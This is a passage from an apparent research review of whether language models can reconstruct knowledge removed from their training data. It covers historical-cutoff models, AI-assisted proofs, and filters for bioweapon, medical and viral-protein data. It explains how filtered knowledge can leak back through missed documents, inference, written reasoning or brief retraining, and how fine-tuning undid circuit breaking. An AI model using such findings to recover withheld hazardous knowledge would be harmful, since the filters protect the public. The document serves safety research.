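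Developers normally turn such a model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on modern conversations, which would bring modern knowledge back in. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period, but then used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training answer only if its words came from a source passage written before the cutoff or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

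#### How later facts get in

Later knowledge can get past a cutoff date because some modern documents carry the wrong year and some old books include a recent introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents containing phrases from after the cutoff, yet an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues avoided using modern AI systems to transcribe scanned pages because these sometimes inserted modern facts into the text.

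The problem was worse in *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026). Liu trained a model on classical Chinese books meant to date from before 1840. The collections gave no publication dates, so Liu initially dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When given the emperors' reign names in order up to the one in use in 1840, the resulting model began to supply the next.

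After rebuilding the collection, Liu searched it for signs of later material that the new cleaning rules had not checked for. The search found at least four whole books apparently written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 editor's notes from 1924. None of Liu's tests of the finished model revealed this material. A developer who checks only a model's answers could likewise miss leftover documents about a forget domain.

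#### What tests of later discoveries have found

Most tests of these models measure surprise, or how little probability a model gives to a text. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events and found that its surprise rose after 1930, most of all for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoff in historical models, while a modern model's surprise stayed about level across the centuries. These results suggest that the cutoffs were mostly effective, but they don't show whether a model could have worked out any later idea.

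Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. They showed the models a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than modern ones of the same design, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the best example, a model called talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues have also proposed testing whether such models can arrive at the helicopter, Turing's theory of computing machines, or xerography, all of which date from just after 1930.

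Tests on physics have gone further with GPT-1900, but they are harder to interpret. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, this version was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation. But choosing an observation that later proved decisive already gives the model a large hint, and the rewards may also favour the modern explanation and so teach it. In addition, the standard base model includes some text from after 1900, according to another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, and the version that scored 0.58 appears to build on that base.

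Failures by these models are weak evidence that an idea is out of reach, because the models are poor reasoners. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple clean-up raised this to about 70%. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77.4%. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that talkie was the best of the models they tested at giving high probability to answers from its own period, but historical models could not compete with commercial ones when they had to write the answers themselves. Working out a new idea requires a long stretch of correct writing, which is what these models do worst.

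### Proofs that no training text contained

Frontier systems provide much stronger evidence of what reasoning can achieve. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed, in 1859. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Nobody had written a proof before, so the training data contained none for a filter to remove.

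According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in an easier setting and then directed it to another where it might be possible to combine two ideas, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore evidence of what a strong model can derive with an expert's guidance, which is more help than the no-hint condition allows.

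Other results needed less expertise from the user. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to produce a proof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The proof used a method no human had thought of.

The model's training data could not have contained a complete proof of a problem that had been open since 1859, although the model could draw on more than a century of published attempts and partial results. A sceptic might suspect otherwise, and TechSpot notes that AI companies have faced criticism when their systems reproduced existing mathematical work.

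Progress is also fast enough that earlier failures are a poor guide to what models can do later. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described an unreleased Claude model's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, though it improved a longstanding result on a related question. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that he saw no way to get from those methods to a proof of the hypothesis. The proof came about three months later.

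A system that can do this could presumably reinvent Moore's voting algorithm, and probably Strassen's method too. Nobody has tested this by suppressing those algorithms in a frontier model, so the only direct measurements are from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. These results almost certainly underestimate what frontier models could recover.

But Claude had all of published number theory to work with and lacked only the proof. A developer who deletes one result but keeps the rest of its field leaves a model in a similar position. If the developer removed the whole field, the model would first have to rebuild the concepts and methods the result depends on. Talkie's attempts at Python show how hard that can be, at least for a small model.

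### What reasoning can derive and what needs measurement

Mathematics and algorithms are especially well suited to step-by-step reasoning because their results follow from definitions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from Kalai and Vempala's distinction between *systematic* facts, which follow from rules, and *arbitrary* facts, which someone has to observe. Anyone who understands decimals can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen either number before, but no rule determines that Stephen King's novel *The Shining* came out in 1977.

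A single topic can include both knowledge that a model can reason out and knowledge that it cannot. A model that has unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm may be able to reinvent it, but cannot deduce its inventor's name. Python's rules are also partly arbitrary, so talkie needed examples in the prompt. Reasoning about texts from 1930 could not have established who would be president in 1936.

Uzunoglu and colleagues place scientific discoveries between these two kinds. The data a model has learned from may make a new statement plausible without settling whether it is true. Suppose that the plausible new statements a model produces are true with an average probability of γ. Then

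expected true statements / expected false statements = γ / (1 − γ)

γ is the fraction of the model's statements that are true. If γ is 0.5, the model produces one false statement for every true one, and if γ is 0.1, it produces nine. A proof checker can easily reject nine false statements in mathematics, but in chemistry someone may have to carry out ten experiments to find the one that works.

A model can still predict some measurements from others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The correct answers came from data released after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models found some of them exactly, and found more when a larger share of the facts in their training data occurred only once. The explanation is that a sample in which many facts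 occur only once has probably missed many others, and a well-calibrated model leaves some probability for those. But the researchers fine-tuned the models on many examples of the same kind of measurement, and a filter for the whole subject would remove those examples. The researchers could also check the models' proposals against the correct answers.

The results of the algorithm study and the mathematical proofs therefore apply best to withheld knowledge that follows from retained premises and that a user can check easily. A method of attacking a piece of software, for example, follows from the program's code, and the user can try it at once. The results apply less well to a laboratory procedure. A model might derive the general approach but not the right temperature or how to recognise a culture that is about to fail. Several such details may have to be right together, and a failed experiment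 often doesn't show which one was wrong.

Swanson formed his fish-oil hypothesis by reading and reasoning alone, but it took a trial with patients to show whom the treatment helped. GPT-1900's physics problems also depended on measurements, which the prompt supplied. The people who first made these discoveries had no text that stated them, but they had laboratories and patients as well as books. A model without a laboratory can partly compensate if a user runs the experiments it suggests and reports the results.

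## What language models trained on filtered data still know

Other researchers have removed a single subject from otherwise ordinary data, rather than everything after a cutoff date, and trained new language models on the rest. The only text explicitly about the subject in such a model's training data is whatever the filter missed. If the model can still answer questions about the subject, it must have learned the answers from that text, inferred them or guessed them.

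### A biology filter at 6.9 billion parameters

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons from training data. It measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. One question is which viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

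Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers on the subject. Documents that contain at least two of these terms go to the second stage, a small language model fine-tuned to classify documents as on or off the subject. For the strong filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For the weak filter, they did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in a final phase, when the data contained more scientific papers and practice questions.

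The blocklist is imprecise. On labelled test documents, it flagged 98% of those about the subject, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly" as well as "coronaviruses", so an ordinary medical article could easily contain two of them. A filter this broad removes many indirect clues about the subject along with the explicit statements.

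O'Brien and colleagues trained each model from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, so the unfiltered model shows how the filtered ones would have performed without filtering. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, after dropping 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone, and on a *cloze* test, in which the prompt contains no options. For the cloze test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers and counted the question as correct if the right answer had the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

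| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The strong filter brought the cloze score down to chance with little loss of general knowledge. The multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret because they stayed 9 to 10 points above chance. A model can sometimes use general biology to rule out implausible options among the four, and some options may still give away the answer. The model may also have learned part of the subject from text the filter kept. These scores don't distinguish between the three explanations.

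Filtering might also have removed so many practice questions that the model could no longer handle the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, excluding any that the blocklist caught. Both models gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed at about 10, so the filtered model did lack knowledge.

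O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on Wikipedia articles, and the missing knowledge did not return. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a forbidden subject. Unrelated training can restore knowledge that was suppressed, but the filtered models seem to have had little to restore. They still knew less than the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of further training on roughly 300 million tokens about the removed subject.

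To strengthen the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the removed papers so that they contained false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten versions. Surprisingly, this often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the test questions. The papers may also have contained indirect traces of the removed knowledge. A paper with one false finding can still show correctly which viruses, cells and techniques belong together, especially in the set where Claude had to make changes that a non-expert would not notice.

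### The same subject with the passage supplied

O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models an open-book test. They took 1,000 abstracts from the papers on the removed subject and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each one. An expert should be able to answer the question from memory, while a non-expert should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions once without the abstracts and once with them.

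EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same study, describes the filtered model as almost at chance in the closed-book version and close to the unfiltered model in the open-book version. The filtered model still scored slightly lower in the open-book version, perhaps because the best answers draw on both the passage and stored knowledge.

The filter had therefore removed facts about the subject, but the model could still understand text about it. It had learned enough general biology and English from the remaining data to follow an abstract from a field it had hardly encountered. But Claude wrote the questions to be trivial with the abstract at hand, so a model could answer most of them by finding the right sentence. The test doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine several passages, notice what they leave out, or plan an experiment from them.

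### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They describe the models' size only as "medium".

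Researchers compared six ways of recognising harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document. Claude scored highest on a set of artificial test documents, at 0.96 out of 1, but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much. The researchers instead used a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

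(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The model kept two thirds of its small advantage over guessing. Its results on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Neither did its results on harmless chemistry and biology, the subjects most likely to suffer if the filter removed too much.

This looks much weaker than the result in *Deep Ignorance*, but part of the difference comes from the tests. By the same calculation, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage on multiple-choice questions and all of it on the cloze test. Chen and colleagues measured this only with multiple-choice questions. They also targeted harmful documents, whereas the blocklist discarded much harmless science.

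A classifier's score on test documents can't replace tests of a model trained on the filtered data. In one of their negative results, they required Claude to confirm what the small classifier had flagged. Claude had been the best classifier on the test documents, but the filtered model did slightly better on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one, probably because real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents.

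### Medicine, removed by document and by token

Both of these filters accepted or rejected whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared that approach with filtering individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Models this small show no measurable dangerous skill, so the researchers chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closest subject to keep.

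They labeled tokens using a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and picked out about 600 features related to medicine. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. The second rule lets the label cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over all the training data.

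Rathi and Radford handled the medical tokens in two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical words but is not trained to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder replaces each medical word, so the model never reads it. They note that masking could let a model develop some understanding of the medical words it reads, and they cite *Connecting the Dots* as one reason for this concern.

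The main measure in these experiments is the compute slowdown, which is how many times more training compute the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. If model size and data shrink together, as they did in these experiments, an unfiltered model that predicts medical text as well as the token-filtered one would have about 20 million parameters, and one that matches the document-filtered model would have about 330 million.

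After further training to answer questions, all the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did not get noticeably worse in other subjects, except that token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of ten or more, and document filtering reduced it less. One model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Other answers were fluent but wrong, such as one that listed serious diseases as possible causes of dry lips.

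A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activations could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as one using the unfiltered model's, and the gap shrank as the models grew. It was much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models mainly separate words they were trained on from words they were not. If so, a classifier can detect a withheld subject just because the model wasn't trained on it, and its success isn't evidence that the model has reconstructed any of that subject.

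The figure of 7,000 also depends on good labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Missed fragments can therefore greatly weaken an otherwise thorough filter. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly medical, but this also removes some knowledge the model should keep.

### When only the explicit examples go

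The filters in these studies removed whole subjects. Removing only the sentences that state particular facts would leave much more indirect evidence of those facts, and two other experiments suggest that models would use it.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) compares two ways of removing facts from Persian text before a model trains on it. The first deletes only the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as a person and their birthplace, and the model could still recall many of the facts in Persian. The second deletes every sentence that mentions the person, which lowered recall further. Deleting a similar amount of text at random did not have this effect. The model could draw on the same English knowledge under both methods, so the sentences that mentioned the person without stating the fact must have helped. However, the experiment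 continued the training of an existing model, so it doesn't show what a new model would have learned from Persian sentences alone.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) ran a cleaner experiment using chess. They trained models from scratch on records of games in which no check occurs. A player is in check when an opposing piece attacks the king, and must end the attack at once by moving the king, blocking the attack or capturing the attacker. The researchers discarded the roughly 94% of games that contain a check, then replayed the rest to confirm that none did.

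They then showed the models the first check in each of 2,000 other games. The filtered models ranked the player's actual move highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of cases, almost as often as models trained on ordinary games (68% to 71%). But this measure ignores illegal moves, which the filtered models were much worse at avoiding. When a knight gave check, the smallest filtered model put only 57% of its probability on legal replies.

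A stricter test used pairs of positions in which the same piece could make the same two moves, but only the first move ended the check, and so was legal, in one position and only the second in the other. A model that didn't use the position would rank the same move higher both times and get no pair right. The smallest filtered model, with 9.7 million parameters, ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, did so in 78%. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 93% to 97%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the improvement with size is tentative.

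The models probably learn this from how people play when they are not in check. Players also cannot legally make a move that exposes their own king, so a model trained on thousands of games can learn that certain tempting moves never happen. Marosi and Antal tested this in models that could read replies to check but were not trained to predict them. When they also withheld training on positions where a careless move would expose the king, the rest of the data contributed 63% less to the skill. Withholding a random group of positions of about the same size reduced the contribution by 33%.

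The chess models therefore reconstructed part of a rule from its consequences elsewhere. This is easy in chess because the same principle governs positions with and without check, and every game contains evidence for it. There is no such principle from which a model could infer which viral vector works in non-dividing cells.

### Larger models infer better and fall further behind

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filter became more effective as models grew. *Connecting the Dots* found that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring facts that its training documents did not state. But if larger models are better at inference, they should be able to infer filtered information more easily. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

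The two findings are compatible because they come from different measurements. A compute slowdown compares a filtered model with unfiltered ones. *Connecting the Dots* measured only how well each model answered, with no comparison model trained on the answers. Rathi and Radford's filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but the unfiltered models improved faster. A larger filtered model can therefore work out more of a missing subject than a smaller one while falling further behind a model trained on that subject.

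Marosi and Antal measured both effects in chess. To estimate how much the rest of the data taught a model about handling check, they compared its odds of replying legally with and without direct training. The odds without direct training were about 13% of the odds with it in models that were still poor at the rest of the game, but only about 1.4% in the models that were best at it. Model size made no difference to this ratio once overall skill was equal, so larger models fall further behind because they become better at the game overall. In the test with paired positions, however, larger models that had never seen a check did better than smaller ones.

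General progress also helps a model learn the missing subject quickly. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data from which they had filtered 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When the researchers restored the missing text, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In their chess and web-text experiments, models needed less training to learn a withheld skill as they improved at everything else. A larger filtered model can therefore lack more of a subject than a smaller one and still learn it with less training.

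Broad filtering also leaves much less evidence in the data than *Connecting the Dots* did. A broad filter removes most documents related to the subject, whereas *Connecting the Dots* supplied thousands of clues about each hidden city. Many medical facts, such as drug names and doses, are also arbitrary. A larger unfiltered model can memorise more of them, but a filtered model has nothing to infer them from.

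The trend may also be less general than the slowdowns suggest. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medicine from the training data of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. It measured how much less probability the filtered models assigned to the correct answers to medical questions, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no difference from an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering |
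|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The gap stayed about level with document filtering and grew with token filtering. Part of the increase at the largest model may come from heavier filtering, because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of the tokens for that model and 15% for the others. The compute slowdown can grow even when the gap stays level, because each further improvement in prediction takes more compute than the one before. This could explain some of the growth in the slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured, and that part would not mean that larger filtered models are missing more answers.

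#### Where the tested sizes end

All of these trends come from small models. Rathi and Radford stopped at 1.8 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, but only at one size, so their results can't show a trend. The Rust experiment at 7 billion parameters was a single run, and the model was still trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter left in. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tests a way of confining a subject to weights that a developer can delete, uses a model with 254 million parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether the trend carries over to models of biological sequences.

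Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a handful that a search tool brings into the prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues may have used a larger model than that, but they report results for only one size.

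The reversal is plausible because a filtered model's knowledge may not grow smoothly as models improve. If a conclusion depends on three inferences, a model that usually fails at one of them will rarely reach it. A somewhat better model may succeed at all three. Newer models' better performance on two-hop questions may be an example. Extrapolating from models with 1.8 billion parameters would miss such a change.

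### What near-chance recall says about reasoning

A cloze score at chance is good evidence that a model can't recall a subject. It is also evidence that the model didn't infer facts about the subject during training. If the 6.9-billion-parameter model had inferred many of the answers from the documents left after filtering, as GPT-3.5 inferred the identity of City 50337, it should have assigned those answers higher probabilities than the wrong ones.

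The test could miss a small amount of remaining knowledge, though, because chance alone can move the score on 1,076 cloze questions by 2 or 3 percentage points. A model that knows up to about 30 of the answers and guesses the rest could therefore still score 24.4%. This hardly matters for an average, but a developer worried about one critical step would need to test that step directly.

Like most of the other tests in these studies, the cloze test also gives a model no chance to reason in writing. Rathi and Radford's models did write free-form answers to health questions, but with 1.8 billion parameters they often became incoherent within a sentence. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold a conversation, and describe them as weaker than other open models of similar size. Even if the researchers had asked these models for a chain of thought, a failure would have been little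 evidence of how a strong reasoner would do.

A chain of thought could make a large difference, as it did for GPT-4o on two-hop questions. A filtered model as strong as GPT-4o might likewise score near chance when answering questions about a removed subject directly, but do much better after writing a page of reasoning from the biology it kept. None of these studies trained such a model, so its score with written reasoning is unknown.

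Reasoning would help more on some questions than on others. WMDP-Bio includes questions about what researchers observed in particular experiments, which a model can't deduce. It also includes questions about which attributes a bioterrorist agent must have, and someone with general knowledge of disease could work out much of the answer. An average score over both kinds can't show whether a filter removed the part of a subject that can be inferred or only the part that has to be looked up.

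A model with a low score can also be close to having a skill. Marosi and Antal trained a model on molecules written as strings of characters, in which a digit marks the point where a ring of atoms closes. They withheld all training on when to write that digit. The model gave the digit a probability of 0.0004 in the places where it belonged, far worse than guessing. Two steps of training on the missing digits raised this to 0.36. The model had apparently already learned most of what it needed to recognise where a ring should close, and mainly had not learned to write the digit there.

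## Protein models trained without viral sequences

Protein language models process proteins as strings of characters, as Marosi and Antal's model did with molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string with one letter for each amino acid in the chain. Training hides some of the letters, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor, called *homologues*, have similar strings, so what a model learns from one can help it predict another. A model trained without any viral proteins may still predict them fairly well, using patterns learned from other proteins.

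How far this transfer reaches depends on what the model has learned. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) concluded that ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns statistical patterns left by evolution. These patterns are most useful for close relatives, whereas the physics of how a protein chain folds would apply to every protein. According to the University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response*, ESM-2 could identify where mutations were likely to accumulate in the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2 because it had learned from related coronaviruses, among other proteins. A filter that removed only SARS-CoV-2 would leave those relatives in the data.

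### Four filters and three tests

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with ESM-2's design from scratch on a public collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences. They also trained models on four filtered versions of the collection. Each filter removes everything the narrower ones remove.

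| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close homologues | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

More than 80% of the sequences that the broadest filter removes come from organisms other than viruses. The filter removes them because at least 30% of their amino acids match those of a viral protein.

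The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, the researchers trained only an unfiltered model and models on data from the two broadest filters. The unfiltered model of each size is the counterfactual model for the filtered models of that size.

One test measures how well a model predicts hidden amino acids in proteins it was not trained on. The researchers hide one amino acid at a time and calculate

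error = −average of log(probability given to the correct amino acid)

A model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids would have an error of about 3.0, and a perfect model would have an error of 0.

Another test is how well a model predicts the effects of mutations. Laboratories have made thousands of altered versions of certain proteins and measured how well each one works. The researchers score each mutation by comparing the probability the model gives to the new amino acid with the probability it gives to the original. They rank the mutations by this score and compare the ranking with the laboratory's. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The main benchmark contains 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.

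The last test measures how well a simple classifier can use the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids touch in the folded protein despite being at least 24 positions apart in the chain. The researchers fitted the classifier on 20 non-viral proteins and tested it on 1,403 viral proteins and an equal number of similar non-viral ones.

### Larger models and their viral relatives

The table shows how filtering changed the results on viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. The middle column gives the additional error when the filter also removes the homologues.

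| Model size (parameters) | Rise in error, all viruses removed | Further rise, homologues also removed | Change in mutation correlation, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 means that the filtered model typically assigned about 16% less probability to the correct amino acid. On non-viral proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, a change of less than 1% in probability. Contact predictions for viral proteins also got worse by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points at the three largest sizes, while those for non-viral proteins improved slightly at the two largest.

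The filtered models improved on viral proteins as they grew, but the unfiltered models improved more. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the mutation correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with all viral sequences removed. The smaller gain is evidence of transfer, because the filtered models were trained on no sequences labelled as viral. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model improved by almost exactly the same amount.

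Some of this transfer seems to have come from the non-viral homologues. Removing them made no measurable difference to the two smallest models. In the largest model, it raised the error further, by half as much as removing the viral sequences had, so larger models apparently learned more about viruses from the homologues. For viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses, the homologues may have mattered more than the viral sequences. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing all viral sequences raised the error on this group by only 0.029. The broadest filter left the error 0.068 higher than the narrowest filter, which removes none of this group's sequences.

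Some of the relatives may themselves be viral. Many viruses insert their genes into their hosts' genomes, and a database may list the resulting proteins under the host. A filter that relies on the database's labels would miss them. The model would then be learning from viral sequences the filter missed, and the experiment can't distinguish this from genuine transfer between organisms.

### One family accounts for most of the loss

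Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, made up 18% of the viral test sequences. They accounted for about 78% of the rise in error in the largest model trained without viral sequences, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. They are also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues are confident that mutation predictions got worse. The correlation fell by 0.34 across six experiments on retroviruses, by 0.02 across nine on the influenza family, and by 0.01 across five on a family of bacterial viruses.

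The loss on influenza was probably small because the unfiltered model knew little about influenza proteins, though the filtered model may instead have worked them out from other data. The unfiltered model predicted retroviruses much better than any other family, with an error of 1.05 compared with 1.64 for the next best. At the two largest model sizes, the broadest filter tended to worsen predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well. *Evaluating variant effect prediction across viruses* reports that leading protein language models do substantially worse on viral proteins than models built from alignments of a protein's relatives. A small loss is therefore evidence of transfer only if the unfiltered model was good at the task.

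The narrower filters test transfer between virus families more directly. When the researchers removed only the families that infect humans, or only those that infect eukaryotes, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on the removed families. Most of the larger losses elsewhere were in families with few test sequences, where the estimates are unreliable. The removed families had therefore taught the model little about the ones that stayed. Research by Gordon and colleagues suggests why. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that they used influence functions, the technique that Dai and colleagues applied to grammar, and found that a protein's homologues were the most influential training data.

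Narrow filters do little damage to the model, but they also give little protection against any virus family that the developer left off the list. Broadening the filter has diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the average viral error only 1.6 times as much, because the narrowest filter already covered the retroviruses.

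### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers have already released biological models with viral data left out. Evo 2 is a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). The model predicted the excluded genomes poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results, so training on bacterial viruses evidently did not make up for the missing ones. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion.

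ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus-related data from the model's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also trained an unfiltered model with the same amount of compute. Filtering lowered the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations' effects from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on others. A standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another, which takes no account of the protein involved, also scores about 0.17 on viral proteins, so on average the filtered model ranked viral mutations no better than the table did.

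ESM3-open kept much more of its ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins. Its score fell from 0.60 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar difference in their mutation experiments. At the two largest sizes, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's fitness, meaning how well it does its job, more than predictions of its stability. They take this as a sign that some kinds of prediction transfer better than others, though only six of the viral experiments in the main benchmark measured stability. A plausible reason is that every protein has to fold and hold together, so a model can learn about this from any organism, while few proteins outside viruses help a virus enter a cell.

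### Learning from permitted measurements

Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether harmless laboratory data could bring back some of the lost performance. They took the largest model trained with the broadest filter and trained it further on measurements of mutations from 122 experiments, none of them on viral proteins. They then tested it on 18 viral experiments. Its correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model had scored 0.257 before any such training, so the filtered model had closed

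(0.214 − 0.141) / (0.257 − 0.141) = 0.073 / 0.116 ≈ 63%

of the gap. On 16 viral experiments from another benchmark, with no close relatives among the proteins used in this training, it closed 33%.

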